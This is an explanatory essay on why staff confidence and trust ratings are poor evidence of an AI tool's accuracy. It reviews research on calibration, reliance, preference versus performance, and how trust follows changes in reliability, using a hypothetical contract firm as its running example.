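# Why users' confidence ratings are poor evidence that an AI tool is reliable

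## What a confidence rating measures and what reliability means

Organisations often judge an AI tool by asking the people who use it. Suppose a firm gives its staff an AI assistant for questions about contracts. After three months, 85% of them say in a survey that they are confident in the assistant, and management concludes that it is accurate, although nobody has checked its answers. The survey measured what staff believe, while accuracy depends on how many answers are right. Management is assuming that staff would have been less confident if the assistant had been wrong more often, which may be true but needs its own evidence.

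### Four things a survey may ask about

"Confident in the assistant" can mean several things, and a loosely worded survey will mix them.

The narrowest kind of confidence rating is a user's estimate of how likely a particular answer is to be right. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) collected such ratings in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. They showed people a question with a language model's answer and explanation, and asked for the probability that the answer was correct. Researchers can compare each rating with whether the answer was in fact correct.

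Trust is an attitude towards the tool as a whole. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) describes it as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Questionnaires measure trust by asking people whether they agree with a set of statements. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) used four, including "I think I can trust the AI" and "I trust the AI to keep my best interests in mind". Agreement with the statement about best interests has no obvious connection to how often the AI is right, yet it counts towards the trust score.

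A satisfaction score measures how good the tool was to use. The international standard on usability, ISO's *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2018), divides usability into effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction. It places accuracy under effectiveness, and users' physical, cognitive and emotional responses under satisfaction. Under this division, a satisfaction score doesn't measure accuracy, so users can give a fast, pleasant assistant a good score even when it gets contracts wrong.

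Finally, people can rate their own performance. Schemmer and colleagues also asked people "How confident do you feel in your decision?" before and after they saw the AI's advice on a case. Both times, the question was about the person's own judgement, not the AI. A lawyer may feel sure of her contract summary because she reread the contract, or because the assistant agreed with her.

Some experiments asked participants how likely a single answer was to be correct, some asked how much they trusted the tool, and others asked them to rate their own work. A result about one of these measures may not hold for the rest.

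### Error rate, ground truth and validation

A tool's error rate is the share of its outputs that are wrong when checked against ground truth, which is the correct answer established independently of the tool and of anyone's opinion of it. For example, Schemmer and colleagues' experiment used a dataset of 400 genuine hotel reviews and 400 that crowd workers had invented, so the researchers knew which were fake without relying on anyone's judgement. Their AI adviser classified 86% of reviews correctly, an error rate of 14%.

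Reliability here means a low error rate on a stated task, since the rate changes with the task. Steyvers and colleagues found that GPT-3.5, a 2022 model, answered 55% of their 350 multiple-choice questions correctly, but they had picked those questions to spread evenly over the model's levels of certainty, so the figure doesn't describe the full set of 14,042 questions they drew from. Similarly, an assistant that does well on standard leases may do badly on the firm's joint ventures.

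Validation establishes whether a tool is reliable by checking it against ground truth on the work it will actually do. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of the US standards institute's risk framework, borrows a definition of validation that requires "objective evidence" of fitness for a specific intended use. It also recommends realistic test sets that represent the expected conditions. The contract firm has neither, and its survey measures only its staff's confidence in the tool.

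Ground truth is harder to establish for some outputs than for others. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, point out that researchers have mostly studied classification tasks, where each case has one right label, and that generated text often has no fixed right answer. A contract summary can be correct about nine clauses and wrong about the tenth, so an organisation has to define what an error is before it can measure how many there are.

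### Calibration and discrimination

When ground truth exists, there are two different ways for confidence ratings to be good. Calibration is about their level. In its simplest form it is a subtraction:

calibration gap = mean confidence − accuracy

A positive gap means overconfidence. Discrimination is how well the ratings separate right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is the area under the curve, or AUC. This is the share of all possible pairs of one correct and one wrong answer in which the user rated the correct answer higher, with ties counting as half. A perfect score is 1, and guessing would give 0.5.

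*How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014) describes a hypothetical person who is bad at calibration but good at discrimination. The paper's numbers can be applied to a set of ten AI answers, six correct and four wrong. In this example, Anna is that person, and her colleague Ben gives every answer the same confidence rating.

| User | Rating of each correct answer | Rating of each wrong answer | Mean confidence | Calibration gap | AUC |
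|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 90% | 80% | 86% | +26 points | 1.0 |
| Ben | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.5 |

Anna's ratings are far too high, but they are useful to anyone who knows her habits, because whatever she marks at 80% needs checking. Ben's average is exactly right, but his ratings don't help anyone find an error. His average may also be right by luck. If he rates everything at 60% regardless of how the tool performs, his average will stay at 60% after the tool gets worse.

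A gap of zero can also hide errors that cancel out. Someone who is 20 points too confident on hard questions and 20 points too doubtful on equally many easy ones has an average gap of zero. Researchers therefore often sort the answers into bands by stated confidence, take the gap within each band, and average the absolute gaps. They call the result expected calibration error.

Real users resemble Ben more than Anna in how well their ratings separate right answers from wrong ones. In Steyvers and colleagues' experiments with ordinary model explanations, people's average AUC was between 0.59 and 0.60. In the ten-answer example, that would mean putting about 14 of the 24 pairs in the right order, compared with 12 by guessing. The probabilities the models assigned to their own answers did better, at 0.75 to 0.78. The participants mostly lacked expertise in the subjects, and specialists might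 do better in their own fields. But participants could see each answer when they rated it, which most staff surveys don't allow.

A staff survey usually collects one overall rating per person, weeks or months after the event. Fleming and Lau show that a single rating can't separate a person's general tendency to rate high from their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* treats average confidence as a measure of that tendency, and notes that people can choose to use the upper or lower part of a scale. The firm's 85% could therefore come from a good assistant or from staff who tend to rate high.

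### Trust and reliance

Reliance is whether a user accepts, checks or overrides an output. Lee and See distinguish this behaviour from trust, which is an attitude. In their account, beliefs about a machine shape the attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes behaviour if circumstances allow. For example, an operator who trusts a system may not have time to switch it on. Schemmer and colleagues describe the opposite case, in which a customer distrusts the bank's adviser but still decides that following the advice is the best option available.

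In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who reported relying more on an AI followed its recommendations more often, but the correlation was moderate (0.425). Their self-reports accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often they followed the recommendations.

In an experiment by Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), reported in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, users' trust ratings did not reflect whether the AI's confidence figures were accurate. Three groups of 42 people got AI advice on which city a photograph showed. The advice was right 70% of the time in every group, but the average confidence shown on screen was 60%, 70% or 80%. Trust ratings did not differ significantly between the groups, although the adoption rate was 40% in the group that saw the low figures, 57% in the group that saw accurate ones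 and 70% in the group that saw the high ones. Similar trust was fair for the predictions, which were equally good in every group, but not for the confidence figures, which were accurate in only one. Only 26% to 29% of the people who saw skewed figures recognised the skew.

Heavy reliance can be good or bad, depending on whether the advice was right. Schemmer and colleagues therefore measure appropriate reliance with two rates. Participants decide alone, see the advice, then decide again.

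- Relative AI reliance (RAIR): of the cases where the person started out wrong and the advice was correct, the share in which the person adopted the advice.
- Relative self-reliance (RSR): of the cases where the person started out correct and the advice was wrong, the share in which the person kept the correct answer.

Someone who accepts all of the tool's advice scores 100% on RAIR and 0% on RSR, and someone who ignores it scores the reverse. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) uses the term "agreement fraction" for how often people agree with the tool. This measure can't show whether people rely on the tool too much or too little, because it rises just as much when they accept bad advice as when they accept good advice.

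In Schemmer and colleagues' control group, 100 people each judged sixteen hotel reviews, half of them with deliberately selected wrong advice. RAIR was 29.6% and RSR was 71.9%, so people kept their own view most of the time, whether or not they should have. A second group also saw which words had driven the AI's verdict. Their RAIR was higher, at 38.9%, a difference of borderline statistical significance (p = 0.05). Average trust was almost the same in both groups (4.40 against 4.45 on a seven-point scale), so a trust survey would not have detected the difference in reliance. These rates can also differ considerably between tasks. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants correctly overrode wrong advice in only about 38% to 40% of trials.

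RAIR and RSR leave out every case in which the person and the tool agreed from the start, including those where both made the same mistake. Such shared mistakes are the worst cases for a survey, because nothing happened to make the user doubt the tool. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies of appropriate reliance and concluded that trust and confidence ratings do not necessarily show whether people rely on AI appropriately. Twenty of those studies used novices, so there is less evidence about professionals.

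### How much a high rating should change a manager's mind

None of this makes ratings worthless. Evidence supports a conclusion to the extent that it turns up more often when the conclusion is true than when it is false. A high rating therefore supports reliability only if reliable tools receive high ratings more often than unreliable ones do.

Suppose, using invented figures, that 80% of reliable tools and 70% of unreliable ones get high ratings from their users. Out of 200 tools, half of them reliable, 80 reliable tools and 70 unreliable ones would get high ratings. So 80 of the 150 highly rated tools, or 53%, would be reliable. A manager who thought a tool had a 50% chance of being reliable should raise that estimate by about three percentage points after seeing a high rating.

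The general rule, Bayes' theorem, works with odds:

odds after the survey = odds before the survey × (share of reliable tools rated high ÷ share of unreliable tools rated high)

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio, which is 80/70, or about 1.14. Steyvers and colleagues follow a common convention for Bayes factors, which are the same kind of ratio, and call evidence moderate above 3 and strong above 10. If reliable tools still got high ratings 80% of the time, unreliable tools could get them only about 27% of the time for the ratio to reach 3. A high rating would then raise the manager's probability that the tool is reliable from 50% to 75%.

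In this example, not getting a high rating is slightly more informative. Twenty reliable tools and 30 unreliable ones don't get a high rating, so the manager should lower the estimated probability that such a tool is reliable from 50% to 40%.

A bigger survey does not necessarily help, because the 80% and 70% are shares of tools, not of people. If an unreliable tool gets a high average because all its users see the same polished answers and miss the same errors, asking a thousand of them instead of fifty makes the average steadier but no more informative. Lee and See call the underlying weakness "poor resolution", meaning that large differences in what machines can do produce only small differences in how much people trust them.

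The contract firm does not know its likelihood ratio. Estimating it would require validating a range of tools and surveying the users of each. A firm that had already validated its assistant would have little need to infer accuracy from a survey.

### From an error to a decision

Suppose the firm's assistant misreads a termination clause. The lawyer using it may or may not notice; the share of errors that users notice is the detection rate. She forms an impression of the assistant from the errors she caught, how quick and fluent it was, and how well she thinks her own work went. Weeks later she may answer a survey, and its wording affects what she reports. A manager uses the average rating to decide whether to renew the licence, extend the assistant to other departments or let staff stop double-checking. If the lawyer never noticed the misread clause, it did not lower her rating, and the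 manager cannot learn of the error from the average.

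## How preference and perceived workload compare with measured performance

The contract firm's management assumed that staff would have been less confident in a worse assistant. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have tested similar assumptions for decades, mostly on screens, menus and cockpit instruments. They have people use a system, measure their performance, and ask what they thought of it. People usually think better of a system when they perform better with it, but the relationship is loose, and they sometimes prefer the design they do worse with.

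Most of this research measures how well people perform with a system, but the firm wants to know how often its assistant is wrong. The two are connected because the assistant's mistakes become the lawyer's if she doesn't catch them.

### How often preference and performance agree

Nielsen and Levy (1994), in *Measuring usability*, distinguish preference measures, which assess how much users like a system, from performance measures, which assess how well they can use it. They checked whether both kinds of measure favoured the same design in 57 published studies. Hornbæk and Law (2007), in *Meta-Analysis of Correlations Among Usability Measures*, report that the measures agreed in about three-quarters of cases.

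That is useful evidence for a manager who has two tools on trial. If she has no other reason to favour either, and the same three-quarters holds for her tools, the one her staff prefer has a 75% chance of being the one they work better with, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 3. But the figure comes from comparisons, whereas the contract firm surveyed its staff about only one assistant. The published papers also lacked the statistical detail needed to measure how strong the agreement was, so a small advantage for one design counted as much as a large one.

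Hornbæk and Law searched 2,090 papers from 2003 to 2005, found 386 suitable studies, and asked the researchers for their raw data. They obtained 73 usable datasets covering more than 2,000 participants. They sorted the usability measures under ISO's three headings of effectiveness (which includes accuracy), efficiency (mostly speed) and satisfaction, and calculated how strongly each pair correlated.

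| Pair of measures | Studies | Average correlation | Studies with a positive correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness and efficiency | 54 | .247 | 87% |
| Efficiency and satisfaction | 45 | .196 | 81% |
| Effectiveness and satisfaction | 39 | .164 | 86% |

A correlation of 1 means two measures rise together in a perfect straight line, and 0 means they have no straight-line relation. All three average correlations are low, and the lowest is between effectiveness and satisfaction. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about .10 to .23, so the relation is probably real but weak.

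### What a correlation of .164 predicts

The squared correlation is 0.027, which means that either measure accounts for just under 3% of the variation in the other.

To see what this means for a single system, suppose that the correlation held across systems and that both measures followed a normal distribution. The best prediction would then be:

predicted effectiveness = .164 × satisfaction

with both measured in standard deviations from the average. Take a system whose satisfaction score is one standard deviation above average, which puts it ahead of about 84% of systems. Its predicted effectiveness is 0.164 standard deviations above average, ahead of about 57% of systems. The uncertainty around that prediction is enormous. With 95% probability, the system's effectiveness lies somewhere between the 4th and 98th percentiles. Without the satisfaction score, the range would have been from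 the 2.5th to the 97.5th.

The calculation is only an illustration, because Hornbæk and Law correlated individual people's scores within each study, not the averages of many systems. Averaging over many users removes some of the noise in individual ratings, so system averages might correlate more strongly. The correlation might also be weaker if all users miss the same problems.

In the studies that recorded both errors and preferences, people made errors about 13% of the time with the interface they preferred and about 18% with the one they didn't. Preference was therefore some evidence of which interface led to fewer errors, but a manager can't use it to work out whether the preferred tool's error rate is 3%, 13% or 30%.

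Six of the studies asked participants how accurate they thought their own work had been, which is closer to a confidence rating. The correlation with measured effectiveness ranged from −.23 to .80, and the average, .22, did not differ significantly from zero. Five studies compared people's impressions of speed with actual completion times, and the average correlation, .30, was not significantly different from zero either. That result is a reason for caution when programmers report that a tool has made them faster. With so few studies, neither result rules out a moderate relation.

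Hornbæk and Law also found that errors made along the way, such as clicking on the wrong menu, correlated more strongly with efficiency (.441) than errors that remained in the finished work (.155). One reason is that a wrong click often slows the user down immediately. A misread termination clause may not slow the lawyer down at all that day, so she has less reason to feel that anything went wrong. This last point is an inference, because the two correlations are with speed and not with satisfaction.

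### Why perceived workload and performance come apart

Organisations also ask whether a tool makes work feel easier. Yeh and Wickens (1988), in *Dissociation of performance and subjective measures of workload*, explain why the effort people feel can change independently of their performance.

Their theory starts from the multiple-resources model, in which a person has several limited supplies of mental capacity. Perceiving and thinking draw on one supply, and responding draws on another. The model also separates vision from hearing, hand movements from speech, and spatial from verbal material. Two tasks interfere with each other much more if they need the same supply. Performance therefore depends on how much capacity people invest, how efficiently they use it, and how far their tasks compete for the same supply.

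A workload rating has a narrower basis. *The Dissociation of Subjective Measures of Mental Workload and Performance* (Yeh and Wickens, 1984), an earlier report for NASA, draws on a model in which people can describe only what has passed through working memory, the small store that holds whatever they are attending to. Automatic processing doesn't use that store, so people leave it out of their ratings. Perceived workload rises with total effort and the load on working memory, but it responds much less to whether two tasks compete for the same mental resources.

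It follows that ratings and performance should separate in three situations:

- When people try harder, their performance improves but the work feels more demanding.
- When people handle two tasks at once, or follow more elements on a screen, the load on working memory makes the work feel harder than their performance would suggest.
- When two tasks compete for the same supply, performance suffers more than the workload ratings indicate.

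Yeh and Wickens had earlier found a gap between perceived workload and performance in an experiment where people tracked a moving target, sometimes while doing a second task. Doing two easy tasks together felt harder than doing one hard task, but people performed better on the two easy ones. In another condition, the display included a predictor that gave people more precise information for controlling the cursor. It improved their tracking, but they had two things to watch, and they rated the workload higher than their performance warranted. Anyone choosing displays by workload ratings would have undervalued the predictor.

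Three further experiments, combining tracking with a memory task, mostly supported the theory. However, Yeh and Wickens had predicted that the demands of perceiving and thinking would affect people's ratings more than the demands of responding, but the two had about the same effect.

On this theory, an AI assistant that reads and drafts for the lawyer should lower her perceived workload whether or not its summaries are right. Checking each summary against the contract would catch more errors but make the work feel harder. A firm that judged the assistant by how easy staff found their work would therefore tend to favour habits that let errors through.

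### Designs that people preferred and did worse with

Smallman and St. John (2005), in *Naive Realism*, describe several such designs from their studies for the US Navy. One tactical display replaced the usual flat military symbols with miniature three-dimensional ships and aircraft. Users preferred the realistic icons and expected them to help. But when the researchers tested naming, memorising and visual search, people consistently identified the flat symbols better. Realistic aircraft icons look alike because real aircraft do, whereas designers had made the flat symbols easy to tell apart. Perspective can also make an aircraft descending towards the east appear to be on the same course as one flying level to the southeast.

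Smallman and St. John tested two aids for people who monitored a busy display and often missed changes, particularly after an interruption. The first was an instant replay, which showed recent events at high speed. People did worse with it than with no aid because they missed new changes while using it, although many participants and many of the researchers' colleagues in human factors had predicted that it would be useful. The second was a plain table that automatically listed important changes. It shortened response times by up to 80% and eliminated missed changes, but users underestimated how much it would help.

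Smallman and St. John's explanation is that seeing feels easy, accurate and complete, so people expect to read a realistic display just as easily. But perception involves a good deal of guesswork, and people rarely notice their mistakes. For example, they underestimate distances towards the back of a three-dimensional scene, and nothing on the screen shows them the error.

Andre and Wickens (1989) note in *Proximity Compatibility and Information Display* that colour coding can make a cockpit display much more attractive without helping the pilot. In their experiments on predicting aircraft stalls, similar colours suited readings that people had to combine, and different colours suited a reading that they had to pick out on its own. Knowing that people generally like colourful displays wouldn't help a designer choose between the two.

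Experts can also misjudge how well a display works. Hegarty (2011), in *The Cognitive Science of Visual-Spatial Displays*, points to the intuition that animation is a good way to explain how a machine works, although a review of several studies found no advantage over still pictures. Statisticians underrated pie charts, which they came to regard as inferior to divided bars during the twentieth century. Careful experiments later found pie charts just as effective for some tasks and more effective for others.

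Researchers write about such cases partly because they are surprising, so the examples don't show how common reversals are. Preference and performance did not agree in roughly a quarter of the comparisons Nielsen and Levy counted, so reversals probably make up at most that share.

### An early test with AI advice

Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) examined the same question for AI decision aids in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*. Participants looked at 24 photographs of meals and judged whether fat made up more than a given percentage of the nutrients on each plate. A simulated AI recommended an answer and was right 75% of the time.

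The AI explained its recommendations in two ways, and 65 participants saw each for half of the photographs. One version listed the main ingredients the AI had recognised, and the other showed four plates it had identified as similar. Participants then said which version they preferred, trusted more and found more helpful.

| | Ingredient list | Similar plates |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who preferred it | 63% | 37% |
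| Participants who trusted it more | 65% | 35% |
| Participants who found it more helpful | 68% | 32% |
| Participants' accuracy when the AI was right | 81% | 78% |
| Participants' accuracy when the AI was wrong | 48% | 63% |

People favoured the ingredient list on all three questions, but they were much worse at overcoming the AI's mistakes when they used it. This is probably because mistakes were easier to see when people were shown four supposedly similar plates instead. In one of the study's examples, the AI had confused churros and chocolate with sweet potato fries and barbecue sauce, and anyone who compared the photograph with the four plates could see the mistake.

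Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two versions. Weighting the figures in the table by how often the AI was right gives about 73% for the ingredient list and 74% for the similar plates. The difference appeared only when Buçinca and colleagues looked separately at the cases where the AI was wrong, which matter most for safety. The AI was equally accurate in both versions, so its error rate cannot explain the difference in trust.

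Preferences changed with the task. In a separate experiment, 183 people saw the same kinds of explanation but predicted what the AI would decide instead of judging the meals themselves. This time 62% preferred the similar plates. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that people who had to study the explanations favoured the kind that took less thought, while people making their own decisions could skip the harder explanations and accept the AI's advice. If so, staff may prefer one thing in a demonstration, when they are paying attention to the tool, and another when they are busy with their own work.

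The researchers repeated both experiments with almost identical set-ups and obtained the same main results. The participants were online workers who did a task for about ten minutes, so the study is weak evidence about professionals who use a tool for months. But it shows that a clear majority can prefer the version of a tool that leaves them more exposed to its errors.

Ratings matched performance in another comparison from the same study. Participants who received the AI's recommendations without explanations trusted it less than those who saw explanations (3.17 against 3.56 on a five-point scale), found it less helpful, and gave fewer correct answers (68% against 74%). Someone choosing by survey ratings would have been right to include explanations, but would then have picked the version that was worse at exposing mistakes.

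### What ratings measure well, and when they track performance best

For some questions, users' own answers are the right evidence. Comfort is one, because no outside measurement can show that a user who finds a tool tiring is wrong. Yeh and Wickens quote a group of workload researchers on this point: "if an operator feels effortful and loaded, he is effortful and loaded". Ratings can also reveal differences in effort that performance figures miss, since two tools may lead to equally accurate work while one takes far more effort to use. Surveys can also measure willingness to use a tool, which matters because an accurate assistant is of no use to a firm if nobody uses it. Buçinca and colleagues accept that preference and trust may predict whether people intend to pay attention to an AI and follow its advice.

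Yeh and Wickens also say that workload ratings generally correlate fairly well with performance, and that people usually describe the tasks they do badly as harder. Their theory is about the cases where this pattern does not hold.

Ratings agree most closely with measured performance when people rate each task separately. Across 90 usability tests, Sauro and Lewis (2009), in *Correlations Among Prototypical Usability Metrics*, found correlations of .44 to .60 among the common usability measures at the level of the single task. When they used one satisfaction rating for the whole test, the correlations fell to between .16 and .24, and the variation accounted for fell from 19–36% to 3–6%. Raghavan and Perlman (2000), in *The Difference of Preference versus Performance Can Differ for Concurrent versus Retrospective Ratings*, likewise report that the gap between preference and performance can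 depend on whether people give their ratings during use or afterwards.

Simple measures of performance, such as speed and error counts, also tend to agree better with other measures than judgements of quality do. Hornbæk and Law found that task complexity had no significant effect on any of their three correlations.

Satisfaction questionnaires also vary in reliability. Hornbæk and Law checked whether the questions within each questionnaire gave consistent results, using a scale on which .70 is the usual minimum. Standard questionnaires averaged .81, and none scored below .73. Questionnaires that researchers wrote for their own studies averaged .74, but six of the 20 scored below .70, and the lowest scored .21. Only 11% of the satisfaction measures in the 73 studies came from standard questionnaires.

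The contract firm could therefore have learned more from a standard questionnaire rating individual summaries, filled in as staff used them, than from one overall rating after three months.

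## Whether trust ratings follow changes in reliability

Suppose a software update makes the contract firm's assistant wrong twice as often. Management can learn of this from the staff survey only if ratings then fall. Researchers have tested whether ratings follow reliability by changing a tool's accuracy and recording how much users say they trust it. Trust usually rises and falls with accuracy, but how far and how fast depends on what users find out about the tool's answers.

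### What well-calibrated trust would look like

Lee and See call trust well calibrated when it matches what the machine can do. People who trust a machine too much tend to rely on it when they shouldn't, and those who trust it too little ignore good advice. Trust can also have poor resolution, meaning it differs little between good and bad machines.

All three faults can occur together. Suppose users estimate the accuracy of three tools at 80%, 82% and 84%, when the true figures are 60%, 75% and 90%. They trust the first tool too much, by 20 points, and the third too little, by 6. True accuracy varies by 30 points across the tools, but the estimates vary by only 4, so they rise by about 0.13 points for each point of true accuracy, compared with a full point under perfect calibration.

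Lee and See also ask whether people trust the right parts of a machine at the right times. A lawyer might reasonably trust the assistant with leases but not with joint ventures, and trust it less after a bad update. One overall rating can't show that her trust varies by task, and it can reflect the bad update only if she has noticed the change.

Measuring whether trust matches accuracy requires ratings on the same scale as accuracy, which most trust surveys don't provide. A trust score of 5 out of 7 doesn't correspond to any particular error rate. Researchers who use such scales can check whether trust rises and falls with accuracy, but not whether users trust the tool too much or too little.

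### Stated accuracy and observed accuracy

Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, separated what people are told about a model from what they see it do. In their first experiment, 1,994 online workers predicted whether people at real speed-dating events had wanted to see their dates again. For each of 40 cases, they made a prediction, saw the model's, and could then change their own. Some participants were told that the model had been 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% accurate in earlier tests, and others were told nothing about its accuracy. All of them saw the same predictions from the model.

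Participants never learned whether any single prediction was right. After 20 cases, a screen showed them their own accuracy so far and the model's, which was always 80%. At the end, they rated on a ten-point scale how much they had trusted the model before and after seeing that screen.

Participants all watched the same model make the same predictions, but the accuracy stated in their instructions accounted for about 5% of the variation in trust before the feedback. After the feedback, which was one screen of results, it accounted for 0.8%. Both effects were statistically significant.

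In a later experiment with 1,042 people, the model got 55%, 80% or 100% of the first 20 cases right, depending on the participant, then made the same predictions for everyone in the second 20. Trust in the second half depended significantly on the accuracy people had seen in the first, whether the instructions had stated the model's accuracy as 50% or 90%. This is good evidence that trust ratings can respond to reliability. But participants saw the model's accuracy on screen as a percentage, so they didn't have to work it out.

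In Yin and colleagues' first experiment, people who had read that the model was 90% or 95% accurate followed its predictions more often after learning that it had been right only 80% of the time. This was probably because they also saw their own results, and only 3.4% of participants had done at least as well as the model. The researchers found that people mostly compared the model's observed accuracy with their own, although this pattern did not hold when a model advertised as 90% accurate was right 55% of the time. A user's trust may therefore reflect how hard she finds the task as well as how good the tool is.

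There are two reasons for caution. Participants rated their earlier trust after seeing the results, which may have changed how they remembered it. Also, 20 cases are a small sample. A model that is right 80% of the time will get between 13 and 19 cases right in about 96% of such samples, so a user whose estimate matched the evidence exactly could still be off by 15 percentage points.

### How quickly estimates catch up

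In *Human behavioral response to fluctuating automation reliability* (Hutchinson, Strickland and colleagues, 2022), participants classified ships on a maritime display with advice from an automated aid. After each ship, they learned the correct answer and then estimated the probability that the aid's next answer would be right. The researchers could compare these estimates directly with the aid's accuracy because both were on the same scale.

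In one experiment, the aid's accuracy switched between 95% and 55% every 40 ships. In another, it started at 90%, dropped to 70%, 50% or 30% for 40 ships, and then returned to 90% for the last 80. Participants got no warning before the accuracy changed.

People's estimates of the aid's reliability moved towards the true figure but did not fully catch up with it. The aid's most recent answer strongly affected their estimates. People who had been through a spell of poor performance also gave lower estimates afterwards, even when the aid was performing well again.

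A simple model of learning, called the delta rule, shows why estimates lag:

new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (outcome − old estimate)

Each outcome is scored 1 if the tool was right and 0 if it was wrong, and the learning rate is the fraction of the gap between the user's estimate and the latest outcome by which she adjusts her estimate. For illustration, the learning rate here is 0.05, and the user correctly estimates a tool's accuracy at 95% just before it falls to 55%. On average, her estimate will be about 69% after 20 more outcomes, reflecting only about 64% of the drop, and about 60% after 40. With a higher learning rate, her estimate would adjust faster but also fluctuate more with chance successes and failures.

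The same rule explains why failures affect trust more than successes do. If her estimate is 90%, one wrong answer lowers it by 4.5 points and one right answer raises it by half a point. After a wrong answer, she would then need eight right answers in a row to get back to 90%. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), 75 people completed 40 trials of a memory task with an automated aid, and failures changed their trust more than successes did. This may be reasonable, because when a tool is usually right, an error is more surprising than a correct answer and should count for more.

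The delta rule fits the maritime data better with two learning rates, a slow one for normal use and a fast one that takes over when something seems to have changed. But participants differed a great deal, and some were best described by an estimate that didn't respond to experience at all, even though they were given the right answer after every ship.

### Small losses of reliability

The drops in reliability in the maritime experiments were mostly large. A software update may cause a smaller one, and small drops are harder to notice. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* (2026) analyses how 60 people responded when an aid's reliability fell by 5% or 10% without warning, or stayed the same. They were more likely to report a failure when the drop was larger and when they had monitored the aid for longer, up to 100 trials.

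Part of the difficulty is statistical. A common rule of thumb treats a change as real when it exceeds two standard errors, the typical size of chance variation. The number of outcomes needed is then roughly:

outcomes needed = 4 × accuracy × (1 − accuracy) ÷ (drop in accuracy)²

It takes about 36 outcomes to detect a fall in reliability from 90% to 80%, and about 144 to detect a fall from 90% to 85%. A lawyer who fully checked ten summaries a month would need more than a year to detect the smaller fall, even if she caught every error and recorded every result correctly.

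The formula also suggests that a five-point loss should be easier to spot in a 90% accurate aid than in a 75% accurate one, where spotting it would take 300 outcomes. But after 80 and 100 trials, it took a larger loss to make half of the participants report a failure when the aid had started at 90% than when it had started at 75%. One possible explanation is that some people reported a failure in the weaker aid because of its usual errors, not because it had become worse. Either way, staff with a good assistant may be slow to report that it has become slightly worse.

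### When a few errors lower trust too far

The same people who miss a gradual decline can overreact to a few striking errors. Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) studied this with a betting game in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*. Participants saw 60 questions, each with a simulated AI's answer and stated confidence. The questions had fictional premises, so nobody could know or look up the answers. For each question, they decided whether the AI was right, bet up to ten cents on that decision, and immediately learned the result.

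For the control group, the AI was right about 70% of the time and usually showed higher confidence when it was right. Another group saw ten answers like these, then five wrong answers shown with at least 70% confidence, then 45 more like the first ten. This group bet 5 cents on average, compared with 7 cents in the control group. They were also worse at telling when the AI was right, making the correct decision 78% of the time, compared with 89% in the control group.

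Dhuliawala and colleagues then varied the number of confidently wrong answers:

| Confidently wrong answers | Average bet, up to question 40 | Average bet, after question 40 | Winnings after the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6¢ | 6.8¢ | 207¢ |
| 1 | 6.2¢ | 6.4¢ | 188¢ |
| 3 | 5.9¢ | 5.9¢ | 193¢ |
| 5 | 5.4¢ | 5.3¢ | 158¢ |
| 7 | 5.5¢ | 5.5¢ | 147¢ |
| 9 | 5.6¢ | 5.8¢ | 118¢ |

After question 40, the AI was equally accurate for people who had seen five such errors and people who had seen none, but those who had seen the errors still bet 22% less. Over the whole game, the five errors reduced the AI's expected accuracy only from 70% to about 64%, because some of the answers they replaced would have been wrong anyway. A manager who used the bets to measure the AI's current reliability would have underrated it.

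The bets were also insensitive to the number of errors. Nine errors lowered them no further than five did, and a single error had no statistically significant effect.

Slow learning alone doesn't easily explain why the bets stayed low. With a learning rate of 0.05, a user would have recovered about 72% of the loss by question 40, but the average bet after five errors barely moved. Other experiments have found faster recovery. In Lee and Moray (1992), trust fell when the system developed faults but recovered shortly afterwards. That system did not display high confidence when it made those faults, which may partly explain the difference.

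Distrust also spread to other types of question. When the AI made its confident errors only on maths questions or only on trivia, bets fell by 0.94 cents on the affected type and by 0.53 cents on the other. If lawyers react the same way, bad summaries of joint ventures could lower their opinion of the assistant's work on leases, where nothing has gone wrong.

A bet differs from a trust rating because participants bet on their own decision, so someone could stake ten cents on the AI being wrong. Low bets therefore show uncertainty about when to believe the AI, which is related to distrust but not the same. The game also lasted about seven minutes, and a professional who uses a tool every day may recover differently.

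### Ratings that change when reliability does not

Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, kept a system's accuracy at 80% throughout, yet users' estimates of it changed. They were mainly interested in tools that ask users to correct them. Some participants only marked each output as right or wrong, while others also corrected it. Participants in some groups believed the system was learning from their corrections, although it never changed.

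In the first experiment, 107 people reviewed three rounds of 30 images in which the system had tried to find human faces. After each round they estimated its accuracy. Their estimates were significantly lower after the third round than after the first.

The second experiment used text. The system decided whether passages came from history or computer science textbooks and listed the five words that most influenced its decision. This time, estimates from 144 people rose after every round. A third experiment put the passages in different orders for different participants, in case the original order had caused the rise. Estimates from 94 students still rose between the first round and the last.

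Honeycutt and colleagues kept only participants who recognised at least 75% of the system's errors and at least 75% of its correct outputs. People could judge most individual outputs correctly and still form a false impression of how the system's accuracy was changing. An obvious mistake about a face may be memorable, while a list of plausible words may make a text classifier seem more sensible as people get used to it. The researchers suggest explanations like these, but the tasks differed in several ways, so we can't tell from the experiments which difference mattered.

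Honeycutt and colleagues conclude that correcting objective errors lowered both trust and perceived accuracy, but their results only partly support this. Among people who reviewed images, those who corrected the boxes around faces were more likely to think the system had got worse. However, the difference in their accuracy estimates was borderline (p = 0.050), and their trust ratings did not differ significantly. In the text experiments, giving feedback had no significant effect on trust or perceived accuracy.

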